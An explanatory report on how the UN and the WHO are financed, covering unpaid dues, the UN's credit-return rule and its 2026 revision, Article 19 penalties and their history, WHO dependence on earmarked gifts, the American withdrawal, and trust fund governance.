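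The UN's main reserve is the Working Capital Fund, to which members advance money in proportion to their dues. The UN General Assembly's *Working Capital Fund for 2025* (2024) set the fund at $250 million, enough to cover about 25 days of that year's $3.72 billion regular budget. American dues for the year were more than three times the size of the fund.

The fund was nearly empty before the Trump administration stopped paying. In a February 2025 letter to all members, the UN Secretary-General (2025) wrote that $760 million in unpaid dues had largely drained the fund. The UN had got through the last two months of 2024 by borrowing cash left over from closed war crimes tribunals, according to UN Press' *Budget Committee Confronts United Nations' Chronic Cash Crisis* (2025).

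Salaries take up about 70% of the regular budget, and the UN cannot quickly stop paying people it already employs, so it saves money by leaving posts vacant and postponing purchases. This does most harm to new work, which has no staff yet and can be delayed without anyone voting against it. In February 2025 the UN Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry into abuses in eastern Congo, and Human Rights Watch reports that the inquiry hired its first team members sixteen months later, in June 2026.

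The UN saves cash in peacekeeping by paying its suppliers late, mainly the governments that lend it soldiers and equipment. It could not pay their equipment claims in June 2023 or June 2024. Most of these governments are in developing countries, so poorer members have been giving the UN interest-free credit to cover what richer members had not paid.

### The rule on unspent money

At the end of each financial period, the UN compares its approved budget with what it spent and credits the difference to members, who subtract it from a later bill. This rule is about 75 years old and makes sense when everybody pays, because it stops officials from saving up money to spend on things members never approved. But the UN had to use the approved budget in this calculation, not the cash it had collected. If it spent less because a member had not paid, the missing money counted as unspent and the UN had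 to credit it to members.

Suppose the UN's approved budget is 100 every year. In the first year members pay 77, the UN spends all of it, and the missing 23 counts as unspent. The UN credits members with that 23, so the next bill is only 77. If members again pay 77% of the bill, about 59 arrives. The UN then counts 41 as unspent, bills members for 59 in the third year and collects about 46. Each year's bill equals the cash collected the year before, so if members always pay a fraction *p* of the bill, the cash in year *n* is 100 × *p*ⁿ.

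The 77% is realistic, since the UN collected 76.7% of its regular dues in 2025. The decline is slower in practice, because credits for 2024 were not due back until 2026 and debtors sometimes pay up. Even so, Guterres expected the UN to have to return more than $400 million from the regular budget in 2027 and nearly $900 million from peacekeeping.

Members shared these credits according to the scale of assessments, whether or not they had paid. In the example, a member that owes 22% of the budget but pays nothing still gets a credit of about 5. The other members get back about 18 for work that they had approved but the UN never did.

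One large payer could therefore cut the UN's budget without winning a vote, and the cut kept growing after the year the payer withheld the money. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to End the United Nations’ Current Financial Crisis* concludes that the UN's rules "amplify political non-payment rather than absorb it".

### How close the UN came in 2026

Guterres warned members of financial collapse in a letter of 28 January 2026, saying the UN could run out of cash by July. Unpaid regular dues had reached a record $1.57 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier. He called the situation "categorically different" from past shortages because there were now formal announcements that some dues would not be paid. He named no country, but a UN official told reporters that the United States accounted for about 95% of the debt. The official said that without cash the UN would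 have to close its New York headquarters by August and cancel the September meeting of world leaders.

By the end of April, 106 of the other members had paid in full, which Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, called a 20-year high for the time of year. UN Press' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026) reports that Pollard still expected the cash to last only until the middle of August. On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said, "We don't have cash beyond August," according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). He planned to save the September meeting by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

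At that point China still owed $428 million of its dues for the year. It finished paying on 1 September, and the American payment of $725 million arrived two weeks later. Together these sums equal about four months of the regular budget, in theory enough to fund the UN from September to the end of the year.

The forecast date moved from July to mid-August to the end of August, and the UN stayed open. The forecasts showed what would happen if the large debtors did not pay, and the UN gained time by cutting its spending. In September, payments from the two governments that had caused most of the shortage saved it. The missed dates therefore don't prove that UN officials exaggerate, though a sceptic could conclude that they do, because they had been warning of cash shortages since 2019 and governments had seen each one pass.

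### What resolution 80/270 changed

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/270, which changes when the UN has to return credits but not how it calculates them. Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN still automatically returns money from cancelled earlier commitments, income above the budgeted amount, and unspent money that members paid in for that year. It holds back the remaining credits, which exist only because some dues were not paid, records them in "memorandum accounts", and returns them when the missing dues arrive. If a member is in arrears, the UN applies that member's returnable credits to its debt.

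In the example, the UN would record the missing 23 without deducting it from the next bill, which would be 100. The UN's income would stay at 77 instead of falling to 59, but it would still be 23 short of its budget every year.

The change is a four-year trial covering the regular budget, peacekeeping and the international tribunals. It first applied to the peacekeeping bills of July 2026. The Assembly will review it in the year before the trial ends and decide at its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, whether to continue it.

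Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, expects the new method to save the UN about $1.2 billion in cash over twelve months. Ramanathan said that under the old rule some peacekeeping missions would have had to work with 60% to 65% of their original budgets. Both estimates appear in PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026).

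But the resolution does nothing to make debtors pay. Thibault Camelli's *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works* describes its purpose as "operational, not punitive", and a member that withholds its dues keeps its right to a full share of the credits. The UN also can't use the new rule to build up savings. If members settle old debts and the year's receipts exceed the year's total bill, the UN has to return the excess. Eugene Chen, an independent analyst, told PassBlue that the UN needs a way to keep working when the United States chooses what to pay for, without rewarding it for doing so.

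### Money that arrives too late to spend

China pays everything it owes. The UN official who briefed reporters in January called non-payment far more dangerous than late payment. Work can usually resume when late money arrives, but this is harder at the end of the year because the UN cannot hire people and carry out a year's projects in a few days.

China completed its 2024 payment on 27 December. The UN collected more than 15% of that year's dues in December, spent only 92% of its budget, and was due to return nearly $270 million to member states as credits in 2026. The new rule would not fully prevent a repeat, because the UN would still have to return unspent cash that arrived in the last week of the year. China gets a fifth of these credits, so a late payer can get a small discount.

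The American payment of September 2026 could have a similar effect. When the UN calculates credits, it now counts a member's payments first towards the current year, even if the member meant them to settle an older debt. The United States had paid about $885 million towards the regular budget by mid-September, more than its 2026 bill of $767 million, so the UN would treat its 2026 dues as paid. Most of what the UN has saved this year and cannot spend by 31 December would then count as backed by cash, and the UN would have to credit that money to members.

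### The penalty in Article 19

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote once its arrears equal or exceed the dues it owed for the previous two full years. This is the Charter's only penalty for unpaid dues, and the Assembly considers requests for exemption every year.

The two-year limit lets the largest payers build up debts far larger than the UN's Working Capital Fund. A member whose dues are 22% of the budget can owe almost 44% of a year's budget before it loses its vote, while the fund held less than 7% in 2025. The member can then stay just below the limit indefinitely, without clearing its debt, by paying about one year's dues each year.

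Losing the vote also matters less to a permanent member of the Security Council, because Article 19 applies only to votes in the General Assembly. It could still veto peacekeeping missions and sanctions. It could also block any candidate for secretary-general, since the Assembly appoints the person the Council recommends. The United States had that power in 2026, when members were looking for Guterres's successor, and would have kept it however much it owed. Members cannot expel a debtor that has a veto either, because expulsion needs the Council's recommendation.

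After its September payments, the United States should keep its vote in January 2027, but the margin looks thin. It owed $4.26 billion on 30 September, and two years of its dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping come to roughly $4.3 billion at current budgets. If it paid nothing in 2027, it would almost certainly lose its vote in January 2028.

The penalty puts some pressure on Washington, but a government can pay just enough to keep its vote and still owe the UN the rest. Human Rights Watch prefers penalties like the one the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, recently used when it cancelled a senior American official's appointment as its deputy head because American payments were late. Such a penalty can take effect long before a debt reaches two years' dues, but it risks provoking a member whose money the agency needs.

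### The crisis of 1964–65

The Assembly faced its hardest decision on Article 19 over two peacekeeping forces. It had sent one to Egypt after the Suez war of 1956, and the Security Council had sent the other to Congo in 1960. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, and France refused to pay for the Congo force, which in some years cost more than the UN's regular budget. To cover the gap, the Assembly authorised the UN to issue long-term bonds. The UN sold about $170 million of them, mostly to governments, and the United States bought a large part.

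The Soviet government argued that only the Security Council could decide on military forces and how to pay for them, so the Assembly could not require members to pay for a force that the Council had not agreed to finance. It also had political objections, because it thought that Britain, France and Israel should pay for the consequences of their attack on Egypt, and that the UN had worked against Soviet allies in Congo.

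In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of the two forces were "expenses of the Organization" that members had to share under Article 17. The court answered yes in July 1962, by nine votes to five, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*. The majority reasoned that the Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which leaves some for the Assembly. Only the Council can order coercive action against a state, but these forces had gone in with the consent of the host governments. The majority also read Article 17 as covering the cost of anything the UN properly does to carry out its purposes, not just its offices and salaries.

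The Assembly accepted the opinion, but the opinion was only advisory, and neither government paid. By the time the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union owed more than two years' dues. The United States held that the Soviet vote had lapsed automatically. The Soviet Union replied that taking away a member's rights needed a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, and it threatened to leave the UN if it lost its vote.

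Most members did not want to choose between the two superpowers, so for the whole session they held almost no votes and dealt only with business to which nobody objected. When Albania, a critic of both superpowers, insisted on a vote in February 1965, the United States let it go ahead, saying it was merely procedural. That August the United States stopped trying to apply the penalty, and members agreed not to raise Article 19 over the two peacekeeping forces. They called for voluntary contributions to cover the deficit, but too few governments gave.

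The debtors kept their votes even though they had lost the legal argument. Other members could more easily accept losing the Soviet money than losing the Soviet Union itself, which was one of only two superpowers and could have taken its allies with it. France's position also helped the debtors, because applying the rule would soon have taken away the vote of a Western permanent member as well.

In 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union announced that it would pay its debts to the UN, including those for peacekeeping. It faced no new penalty for not paying, but Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and a larger role for the UN.

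### Palme's cap and the Ogata-Volcker report

In October 1985, two months after Congress passed the Kassebaum amendment, the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed that no member pay more than 10% of the UN's budget. He wanted to make the UN less dependent on any one government.

On today's scale, a 10% cap would move 22 percentage points of the budget from the United States and China to everyone else. If the other countries split this in proportion to their current dues, their bills would rise by about 38%, and Japan's share would go from 6.9% to about 9.5%. A complete American default would then cost the UN 10% of its budget instead of 22%. That is still more than the Working Capital Fund could cover, but the UN could survive it with ordinary savings.

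Palme's proposal would have saved Washington much more than the amendment's 20% limit, but the Reagan administration did not take it up. The usual explanation is that American officials expected to lose influence if the US paid less, which would fit Congress's demand for votes in proportion to payments. Many other members had reason to dislike the cap because they would have had to pay more. The proposal lost its best-known advocate when Palme was murdered in February 1986.

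*Financing an Effective United Nations*, a report published by the Ford Foundation in 1993, took a different approach. It came from a group of financial experts chaired by Shijuro Ogata, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, and Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. The group proposed few changes to the scale of assessments and concentrated on when members pay. It wanted them to pay in quarterly instalments, with interest on late payments, and proposed doubling the Working Capital Fund to $200 million. It also recommended a larger reserve for peacekeeping and a single yearly bill for all missions, and advised against letting the UN borrow.

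Charging interest would do more to deter late payment than refusal to pay. At 5% a year, China would have owed about $12 million in interest for holding back $428 million from February to September 2026. That is a small sum for China, but it would end the financial advantage of waiting. A government that denies it owes the debt is unlikely to pay interest on it, so the charge would only add to the arrears.

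Governments discussed the report widely and adopted little of it. The Assembly has never charged interest on late dues. Congress was unlikely to pay it, and it would have fallen on poor countries that were late because they lacked the money. The UN still asks for the whole year's regular dues within 30 days of sending the bill. Members came closer to the group's ideas on peacekeeping. In 2019 and 2022 they let the UN pool cash between missions and bill for a full budget year in advance.

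The Working Capital Fund did not pass $200 million, the sum proposed in 1993, until members added $100 million to it in 2023. When proposed, that sum was about a sixth of a year's regular budget. The budget had roughly tripled by 2025, so the larger fund equalled only about a fifteenth of it. Even a reserve of a sixth of the 2025 budget, about $620 million, would have been smaller than the $760 million in unpaid dues with which the UN began that year.

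## The World Health Organization between dues and earmarked gifts

The UN's regular budget depends almost entirely on dues, so it falls short when a large member stops paying. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that sets health standards and coordinates the response to epidemics, has the further problem that dues cover only a small part of its work. Its members approve a budget every two years at their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, and WHO staff then have to find donors for most of it. As a result, donors largely decide which parts of the members' plans the WHO carries out.

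### How dues fell to a sixth of the budget

In 1971, dues supplied 62% of the WHO's money, according to *Strengthening the COVID-19 pandemic response, global leadership, and international cooperation*. For the 2020–21 budget, WHO (2025) puts the share at 16%.

Dues fell behind because members froze them. In the early 1980s the Assembly stopped letting the dues budget grow faster than prices. From 1993 it mostly refused to raise the budget even for inflation, a policy called zero nominal growth. The dues budget was $544 million for 1986–87 and $957 million for 2020–21. American consumer prices rose to about two and a half times their earlier level over that period, so the 2020–21 budget bought roughly 30% less. By then AIDS and a series of new epidemics had added to the WHO's work, and voluntary money, most of it earmarked, paid for the growth.

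The freeze suited the rich countries, which paid most of the dues but had few of the votes. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*, a review of reform proposals, identifies them as the main opponents of ending it. They were still willing to pay for health work. In 2022–23 the United States paid $218 million in dues, which the Assembly could allocate, and gave almost five times as much, $1.065 billion, in voluntary money, according to *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization*. Most of the voluntary money was earmarked for purposes the American government chose.

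The 16% figure is dues as a share of the WHO's whole budget of $5.84 billion, which included polio eradication and emergency operations. Dues came to about 25% of the base budget of $3.77 billion, which covers the WHO's regular work. Members later set a target for dues of 50% of the base budget. The planned rise is therefore from about 25% to 50%, but people often describe it as a rise from 16% to 50%, which makes it look bigger than it is.

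### Which programmes got the money

WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) lists how much the organisation had raised for each area of work by the end of March 2025, fifteen months into the two-year budget.

| Area of work | Approved budget ($ million) | Money raised ($ million) | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio eradication | 694 | 1,114 | 160% |
| Access to essential health services | 1,535 | 1,643 | 107% |
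| Access to medicines, vaccines and tests | 319 | 320 | 100% |
| Preventing epidemics and pandemics | 324 | 245 | 76% |
| Reducing health risk factors | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies | 486 | 282 | 58% |
| Preparing countries for emergencies | 405 | 201 | 50% |
| Protecting people from the cost of illness | 113 | 49 | 44% |

Five years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO had raised half of the amount its members had approved to prepare countries for the next emergency. Its best-funded areas included most of its programmes against particular diseases, which attract earmarked gifts.

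The percentages are a rough guide. The WHO warns that its polio budget changes with events, so 160% does not mean the polio programme had money to spare. A low percentage can also mean members approved an unrealistic budget. The WHO had not yet assigned $369 million of its base funding to any area, but even with all of that money, the three health emergency programmes would still have been more than $100 million short.

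The WHO tries to even out funding across its programmes with its flexible money, which consists of dues, core voluntary contributions and the overhead it charges on grants. This money makes up about 30% of the funding for emergencies, a larger share than in the better-funded disease programmes, but there is too little of it to close the gaps.

The lack of flexible money also left the WHO $317 million short of what it needed to pay its existing staff in 2025, even though it had funding for 96% of its base budget, counting gifts it still expected. A grant for one project cannot pay the salary of someone who works on another. Headquarters had raised 114% of its base budget, while the office for Africa had raised 69% and the one for the Americas 57%.

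Donors are only partly to blame for the imbalance, because members had some of the same preferences. *One step forward, one step sideways*, an article on research into neglected diseases, reports that WHO spending in Africa and the Western Pacific favoured infectious diseases over injuries and noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, relative to the harm each causes. The imbalance appeared in the regular budget, which members controlled, as well as in voluntary funding, where it was greater.

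### The 1980s withholding and the drug industry

In 1977 the WHO published its first list of essential medicines, about 200 drugs that it thought every health system should have. It then helped poor countries buy them cheaply, often as generics, and Western drug companies objected. The historians Theodore Brown, Marcos Cueto and Elizabeth Fee wrote in 2006 that the United States withheld its dues from the WHO in 1985 partly in protest at this programme, and many later accounts repeat the claim.

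The industry and its allies were certainly hostile. In November 1985 the WHO held a conference in Nairobi on the use of medicines. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank with influence on the Reagan administration, warned in *Saving the World Health Organization from a Poison Pill* (1985) that activists at the conference would push for a "medical needs" clause in national drug laws, which would keep a new drug off the market unless it was better or cheaper than existing ones. The foundation pointed out that the United States paid 25% of the WHO's budget, but it only asked American delegates to argue against the clause and did not suggest withholding dues. A letter about the conference in the files of the Reagan Library (2022), apparently from the drug industry's trade association, mentions getting Western governments to oppose extra funding for certain committees, which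 is also a much narrower aim than cutting the WHO's dues.

GAO's *Implications of Reductions in U.S. Funding* (1986), an audit for Congress, gives a different explanation for the shortfall. The WHO expected to lose about $35 million of the $136 million the United States owed for 1986–87, $27 million because of the Kassebaum amendment and $8 million because of the federal deficit-reduction law. Congress had passed the amendment three months before the Nairobi conference to win more say over UN budgets, and it applied to every UN agency that drew more than 20% of its dues from the United States, including those for farming, labour and aviation.

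The State Department had some discretion over the deficit cuts and used it to favour agencies it considered "responsive to U.S. interests". In 1986 it cut American dues to the aviation and atomic energy agencies by 2.15%, to the WHO by 4.3% and to the UN itself by 7.11%. The WHO's director-general, Halfdan Mahler, complained that the United States had "wrongly and unfairly" singled out the WHO. Drug policy may have been one reason for the WHO's lower rating, although the auditors do not mention it. But the WHO would have received only about $1.5 million more if its cut had been 2.15%.

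The auditors also found that the United States had never told the WHO which programmes in the regular budget it liked or disliked. American officials in Geneva said they expressed such preferences only through voluntary gifts, and named essential drugs among the programmes the United States singled out this way. The WHO spread the expected cut across all its regions and headquarters, so the loss did not fall especially on the essential drugs programme.

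The shortfall later grew far beyond this forecast. In July 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Shortchanging World Health* put the missing American money at $118 million, close to the entire American share of a two-year budget. The 1986 audit cannot explain a gap of that size, and someone in the administration may have been content to let the WHO wait for its money. However, the UN was also short of American money at the time. An earlier editorial, the Los Angeles Times' *Endangering World Health*, treated the WHO's losses as a side effect of the campaign to change how the General Assembly adopts its budget.

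If the withholding was meant to stop the medicines programme, it failed. The WHO still updates its list of essential medicines every two years. The Assembly never adopted the binding code on drug marketing that the industry feared, but Mahler had been resisting such a code before the withholding began. The drug industry probably welcomed the withholding, but there is little evidence that the industry caused it.

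### Two threats over single decisions

The United States came closest to buying a particular WHO decision in 1989, when Baker threatened to end American funding and members then postponed the Palestine Liberation Organization's application to join. Before the vote, Winters of the Heritage Foundation urged American delegates in *Political Poison for the World Health Assembly* to make sure everyone understood what admission could cost. The PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, accused the United States of "blackmail".

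Other governments had their own reasons to vote for delay. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Health Agency Averts Crisis, Postpones Its Decision on PLO* reported that Western countries did not think Palestine qualified as a state, because it controlled no territory. Some also feared that its admission would lead to Israel's expulsion. The threat probably still mattered to members that sympathised with the PLO but relied on the WHO's programmes. They could also give way easily, since postponing the application left the WHO's health work unchanged.

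In April 2003 the WHO and the UN's food agency were about to publish a report by independent experts, which advised that sugars added to food, together with those in honey and fruit juice, should supply less than 10% of a person's energy. The Sugar Association, an American trade group, wrote to the WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, threatening to expose what it called the report's dubious science and to ask Congress to challenge future American funding for the WHO. Two senators from sugar-growing states asked the US health secretary to get the report withdrawn. The *Guardian* obtained the association's letter and published the story.

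Brundtland released the report that month with the 10% limit in it, and Congress did not cut the WHO's funding. The Sugar Association had no money of its own to withhold, so it would have had to persuade Congress to give up work on epidemics over a dietary guideline. The threat also became public, so any retreat would have looked like surrender to an industry and damaged trust in the WHO's other advice.

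The industry had more success in 2004. In January the US health department sent the WHO a long critique of the report, and in May the Assembly adopted a global strategy on diet that advised people to limit sugar but left out the 10% figure. Fear of losing American funding may have contributed. But the Assembly usually adopts such strategies by consensus, and developing countries that export sugar had also objected, so the Assembly might have left out the figure even if nobody had mentioned money. In 2015 the WHO issued a formal guideline with the 10% limit and suggested that 5% would be better still.

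### What the Gates Foundation paid for

The Gates Foundation has no vote in the Assembly and owes no dues, but it supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, more than any government except the United States. Critics have long said that this funding gives it power over the WHO's agenda. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London tested the claim by using the foundation's published records to sort every grant it made to the WHO from 2000 to 2024 by purpose. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* summarises their findings.

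The foundation made 640 grants worth $5.5 billion. More than 80% of the money was for infectious diseases, and almost 60%, or $3.2 billion, went to polio alone. Strengthening health systems got $37.4 million, or 0.7%, and water and sanitation got 0.2%. Less than 1% went to noncommunicable diseases, which cause 74% of the world's deaths and are among the WHO's priorities.

These figures show that the foundation's priorities differ from the WHO's, but they are weaker evidence that the foundation changed the WHO's priorities. The Assembly resolved to eradicate polio in 1988, twelve years before the foundation existed, so the largest part of the money paid for a goal that members had already chosen. A disease's share of deaths is also a poor guide to how much the WHO should spend on it. Vaccinating children in remote districts is expensive, while much of the WHO's work on cancer and heart disease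 is advice to governments on matters such as tobacco taxes.

The foundation also gives little for noncommunicable diseases elsewhere. *An analysis of policy and funding priorities of global actors* found that these diseases received 1.84% of the foundation's health funding in 2019. Even so, this was about 10% of what all donors gave for them in poorer countries, and more than any other donor in the analysis gave. The WHO's work on these diseases is short of money mainly because hardly anyone funds it.

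The WHO would probably not do more for health systems if the foundation had given it nothing, because the foundation would have spent the $5.5 billion on vaccines and polio through other organisations. The grants can still pull the WHO away from its other work, because agencies often use core money to attract and manage earmarked gifts. They can also change what kind of organisation it is. By March 2025 the WHO had raised $468 million from all donors for polio in Africa, compared with $912 million for its entire base programme there. An office that gets more than a quarter of its money for one disease will hire people who know that disease, and will find it hard to wind that work down.

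The foundation could have this influence without asking for a particular decision, and the grant records contain no sign that it asked for one. It paid for work it believed in, the WHO accepted the money, and over twenty-four years the two built up a large polio programme while other work waited. This kind of influence is harder to resist than the Sugar Association's threat, because no one at the WHO has to do anything improper. The Queen Mary researchers put much of the responsibility on member states, which had failed for four decades to raise dues in line with the WHO's needs.

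### The plan to raise dues to half the base budget

The pandemic persuaded governments that the WHO needed steadier funding. In January 2021 its Executive Board, a smaller group of members that prepares the Assembly's decisions, set up a working group on the problem. In May 2022 the Assembly agreed to raise dues in steps until they made up 50% of the base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. Members approved a first increase of 20% in 2023 and a second in 2025.

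The second increase was harder to win. In February 2025 China was one of only two countries on the Executive Board to oppose it, citing a "sluggish" world economy, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. African and European members supported it. By May nobody objected, though sceptical governments asked for more efficiency and a clearer account of how the WHO spends its money. Germany's delegate told the Assembly that the rise would protect the WHO against its greatest financial risk, "its dependency on a very few donors", as reported by Anderson (2025) in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*.

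The two 20% increases were to raise dues from $957 million to $1.38 billion per two-year budget, with the United States owing 22% of the total. Without American dues, the WHO can expect about $1.07 billion for 2026–27, or 26% of its base budget. Anderson puts the share at 40%, but the WHO's own figures do not support this. The share was about 25% in 2020–21, so the increases have done little more than make up for the loss of American dues.

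Two more 20% increases in dues would raise their share to about 37% of a budget of the present size. To reach 50%, the remaining members would have to nearly double their dues within two budget cycles.

### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO. He blamed its handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its deference to other governments, and complained that China paid much less than the United States. He listed no reforms that would have kept the United States in, so the WHO had nothing to bargain over.

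The WHO soon concluded that the United States would probably never pay its dues for 2024 and 2025, and cut its expected income from dues by $261 million. The United States also ended several grant agreements, which cost the WHO another $259 million that it had not yet spent. The two losses were almost equal, although the dues were a legal obligation and the gifts were not. Dues give the WHO more freedom in how it spends money, but they did not protect it from losing income when a member decided to leave.

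The WHO had planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27. It reduced this to $4.9 billion in early 2025 and to $4.2 billion by May, when the Assembly approved the budget. Most reports put the cut at 21% or 22%, measured against the original plan, but it was about 15% against the previous two-year budget of $4.97 billion. The main cause was the United States, which had given the WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, though other Western governments were also reducing their aid.

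Regional offices lost 14% of their budgets and headquarters lost nearly a quarter. By March 2026 more than 2,500 staff had left. The WHO stopped some work, such as leading international trials of tuberculosis treatments, and handed some tasks to other UN agencies.

The organisation also had to decide what to do about the missing 22%. Dividing the American share among the other members would have raised each of their bills by about 28%. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) describes the "78% model" that the organisation chose instead. The WHO works out every member's bill as if the United States were still paying, leaves the American share unfilled, and sets a smaller budget to match. This spared the other members a steep rise in the same year as the 20% increase, and it avoided rewarding the United States by having others pay its bill. But the WHO has to absorb the whole loss itself.

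China's bill still rose from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026. About $27 million of the increase came from the new UN scale of assessments, which raised China's share from 15% to 20%. The other $23 million came from the 20% rise in all dues.

### An unpaid bill and an uncertain exit

The WHO's constitution has no rule for leaving. The United States is the only member with a recognised right to leave, because Congress made this a condition of joining in 1948. Congress also required the country to give a year's notice and pay in full what it owed for the current financial year. The notice period ended on 22 January 2026, but the United States had not paid.

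The WHO has therefore not accepted that the United States has left. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that in May 2026 a committee of the Assembly agreed without debate to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 is still unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, told the outlet that the WHO considers the United States a member until it pays.

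Suspending a government's vote puts no pressure on it if it does not want to vote. The threat did work on Iran, which owed $3.29 million and paid enough just before the Assembly met to keep its vote. A future American president who wanted to return might not have to pay much. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, the WHO treated them as inactive members and later let them come back after paying a fraction of what they owed.

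### WHO finances after the May 2026 Assembly

When the Assembly met in May 2026, the WHO still lacked $420 million, or 10%, of its reduced base budget and another $553 million for emergency operations (Sassmannshausen 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*). The fund for the first days of an outbreak response held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. On 17 May, the day before the meeting opened, the WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda.

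Members had also left $184 million of their dues for 2025 unpaid. The United States owed about three quarters of this, and 46 other members had not paid on time either, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Voluntary contributions still made up 83% of the WHO's revenue in 2025. Only 8% of the voluntary money that went to its approved programmes was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme.

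Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said in February 2026 that the WHO had avoided a worse shock only because members had agreed to raise their dues (PINA, *Global health systems at risk as funding cuts bite, warns WHO*, 2026). Without the increases, the remaining members would owe about $750 million for 2026–27 instead of $1.07 billion, a difference of nearly 8% of the base budget. But the increases replaced less than a third of the $1.1 billion that the WHO cut from its plan, and the WHO adjusted mostly by doing less.

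WHO officials planned to discuss the next increase, for 2028–29, with regional groups of members in the autumn of 2026. The Assembly is due to decide on it in May 2027, around the time it chooses Tedros's successor.

### Whether dependence moves to China

With the United States gone, China owes about a quarter of the dues the WHO can expect to collect. For now, dues are such a small part of the budget that China's cover only 6.6% of the base programme. If dues reached 50% of a $4.2 billion budget and the United States stayed away, China would pay about $540 million every two years, or nearly 13% of the budget. The WHO would then depend on China almost as much as it once did on the United States, which supplied about 15% of its total budget, according to *The Trump presidency*, an article on the effects of American policy on global health.

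As elsewhere in the UN system, China would have less control over spending than the United States had, because China pays mostly dues, whereas American money was mostly voluntary. If China disliked an investigation into the origins of a pandemic, it could not withdraw its dues from that investigation alone.

China has so far given the WHO little money whose use China can direct. At the May 2025 Assembly it promised $500 million over five years, but Anderson could not establish whether this included the increase in its dues. That increase comes to about $250 million over five years, so up to half of the promise may be dues that China already owed.

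China has also got its way at the WHO without being a large funder. In 2017 the organisation stopped inviting Taiwan to observe the Assembly, as Beijing wanted, when China paid about 8% of the dues and the United States paid 22%. Most members recognise Beijing's claim to represent China and vote accordingly. Larger American contributions did not prevent this, and Trump complained for years that the WHO favoured China even though it paid far less than the United States.

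Private donors could gain more influence from the American exit than China does. Undark (2025) reported that the Gates Foundation was about to become the WHO's largest funder, and unlike China, it can choose the purpose of every grant. Higher dues would limit this influence, since the Assembly could spend them on work that donors neglect.

Higher dues would do less to protect the WHO from another large member leaving. Under the present scale, the United States, the richest member, owes 22% of the dues, so the more the WHO relies on dues, the more it loses if the United States stops paying. If dues made up 50% of the base budget, an American default would cost the WHO 11% of that budget, not counting any withdrawn gifts. To reduce that risk, members would have to lower the ceiling on the largest shares, as Palme proposed for the UN in 1985, and most of them would then pay more.

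## Trust funds and the evidence on earmarked money

A donor to an international body's trust fund often gets seats on the committee that selects the fund's projects, so it can keep choosing how the money is used for years, whereas a donor that makes a single grant chooses its purpose only once. How much control a trust fund donor has depends on the fund's rules and on how many other donors pay into it.

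### How a trust fund is governed

A trust fund starts with an agreement between the organisation and its donors on the fund's purpose, how projects will be chosen and what reports donors will get. The organisation spends the money under its own financial rules, and its full membership does not normally vote on the projects.

Donors can decide much of how their money is used when they draft the purpose. An agreement to fund "peacebuilding in West Africa" lets the organisation's staff choose which places and problems to work on, whereas a donor that specifies "training for border police in two named countries" has already made most of those choices. Seats on the committee matter more when the purpose is broad, because more is left to decide.

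Some committees approve projects themselves, while others only advise the official who decides. The difference matters less when one donor supplies all the money, because an official who keeps overruling that donor may soon lose the funding.

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, manages pooled funds for individual countries in crisis. According to InterAction's *UN Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms* (2026), the UN's humanitarian coordinator in the country decides on the grants. An advisory board of 10 to 20 people from donor governments, UN agencies, international aid groups and local organisations advises the coordinator first. A donor on the board can argue for a project but cannot award the grant. One weakness is that some of the agencies and aid groups on the board also want the money.

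Some funds at the World Bank have their own governing board. One is the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The Bank holds the money as trustee, but a council of 32 members from donor and recipient countries decides how to spend it. The council normally works by consensus. If it has to vote, a decision needs the support of 60% of the member countries and of donors that gave 60% of the money. Donors and recipients therefore need each other's support to approve a project. No donor has given enough to block a decision alone.

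A board like this protects the fund from any one donor, but it gives no extra freedom to the agencies that carry out the projects. The UN Development Programme, for example, can spend the Facility's money only on work the council has approved. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, count such payments as earmarked for this reason.

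The table compares these two funds with one that China pays for alone.

| | China's fund at the UN | UN country pooled fund | Global Environment Facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | One | Several | Several dozen |
| Who sets the purpose | China and the secretary-general, by agreement | The UN and its partners, in a response plan for the crisis | Member states, in a founding agreement |
| Who sits on the committee | Three Chinese government officials and two UN officials | Donors, UN agencies and aid groups | Donor and recipient countries |
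| Who approves projects | The UN, on the committee's advice | The UN's humanitarian coordinator | The council |
| Who follows the results | The committee | OCHA, which reports to the donors | The council |

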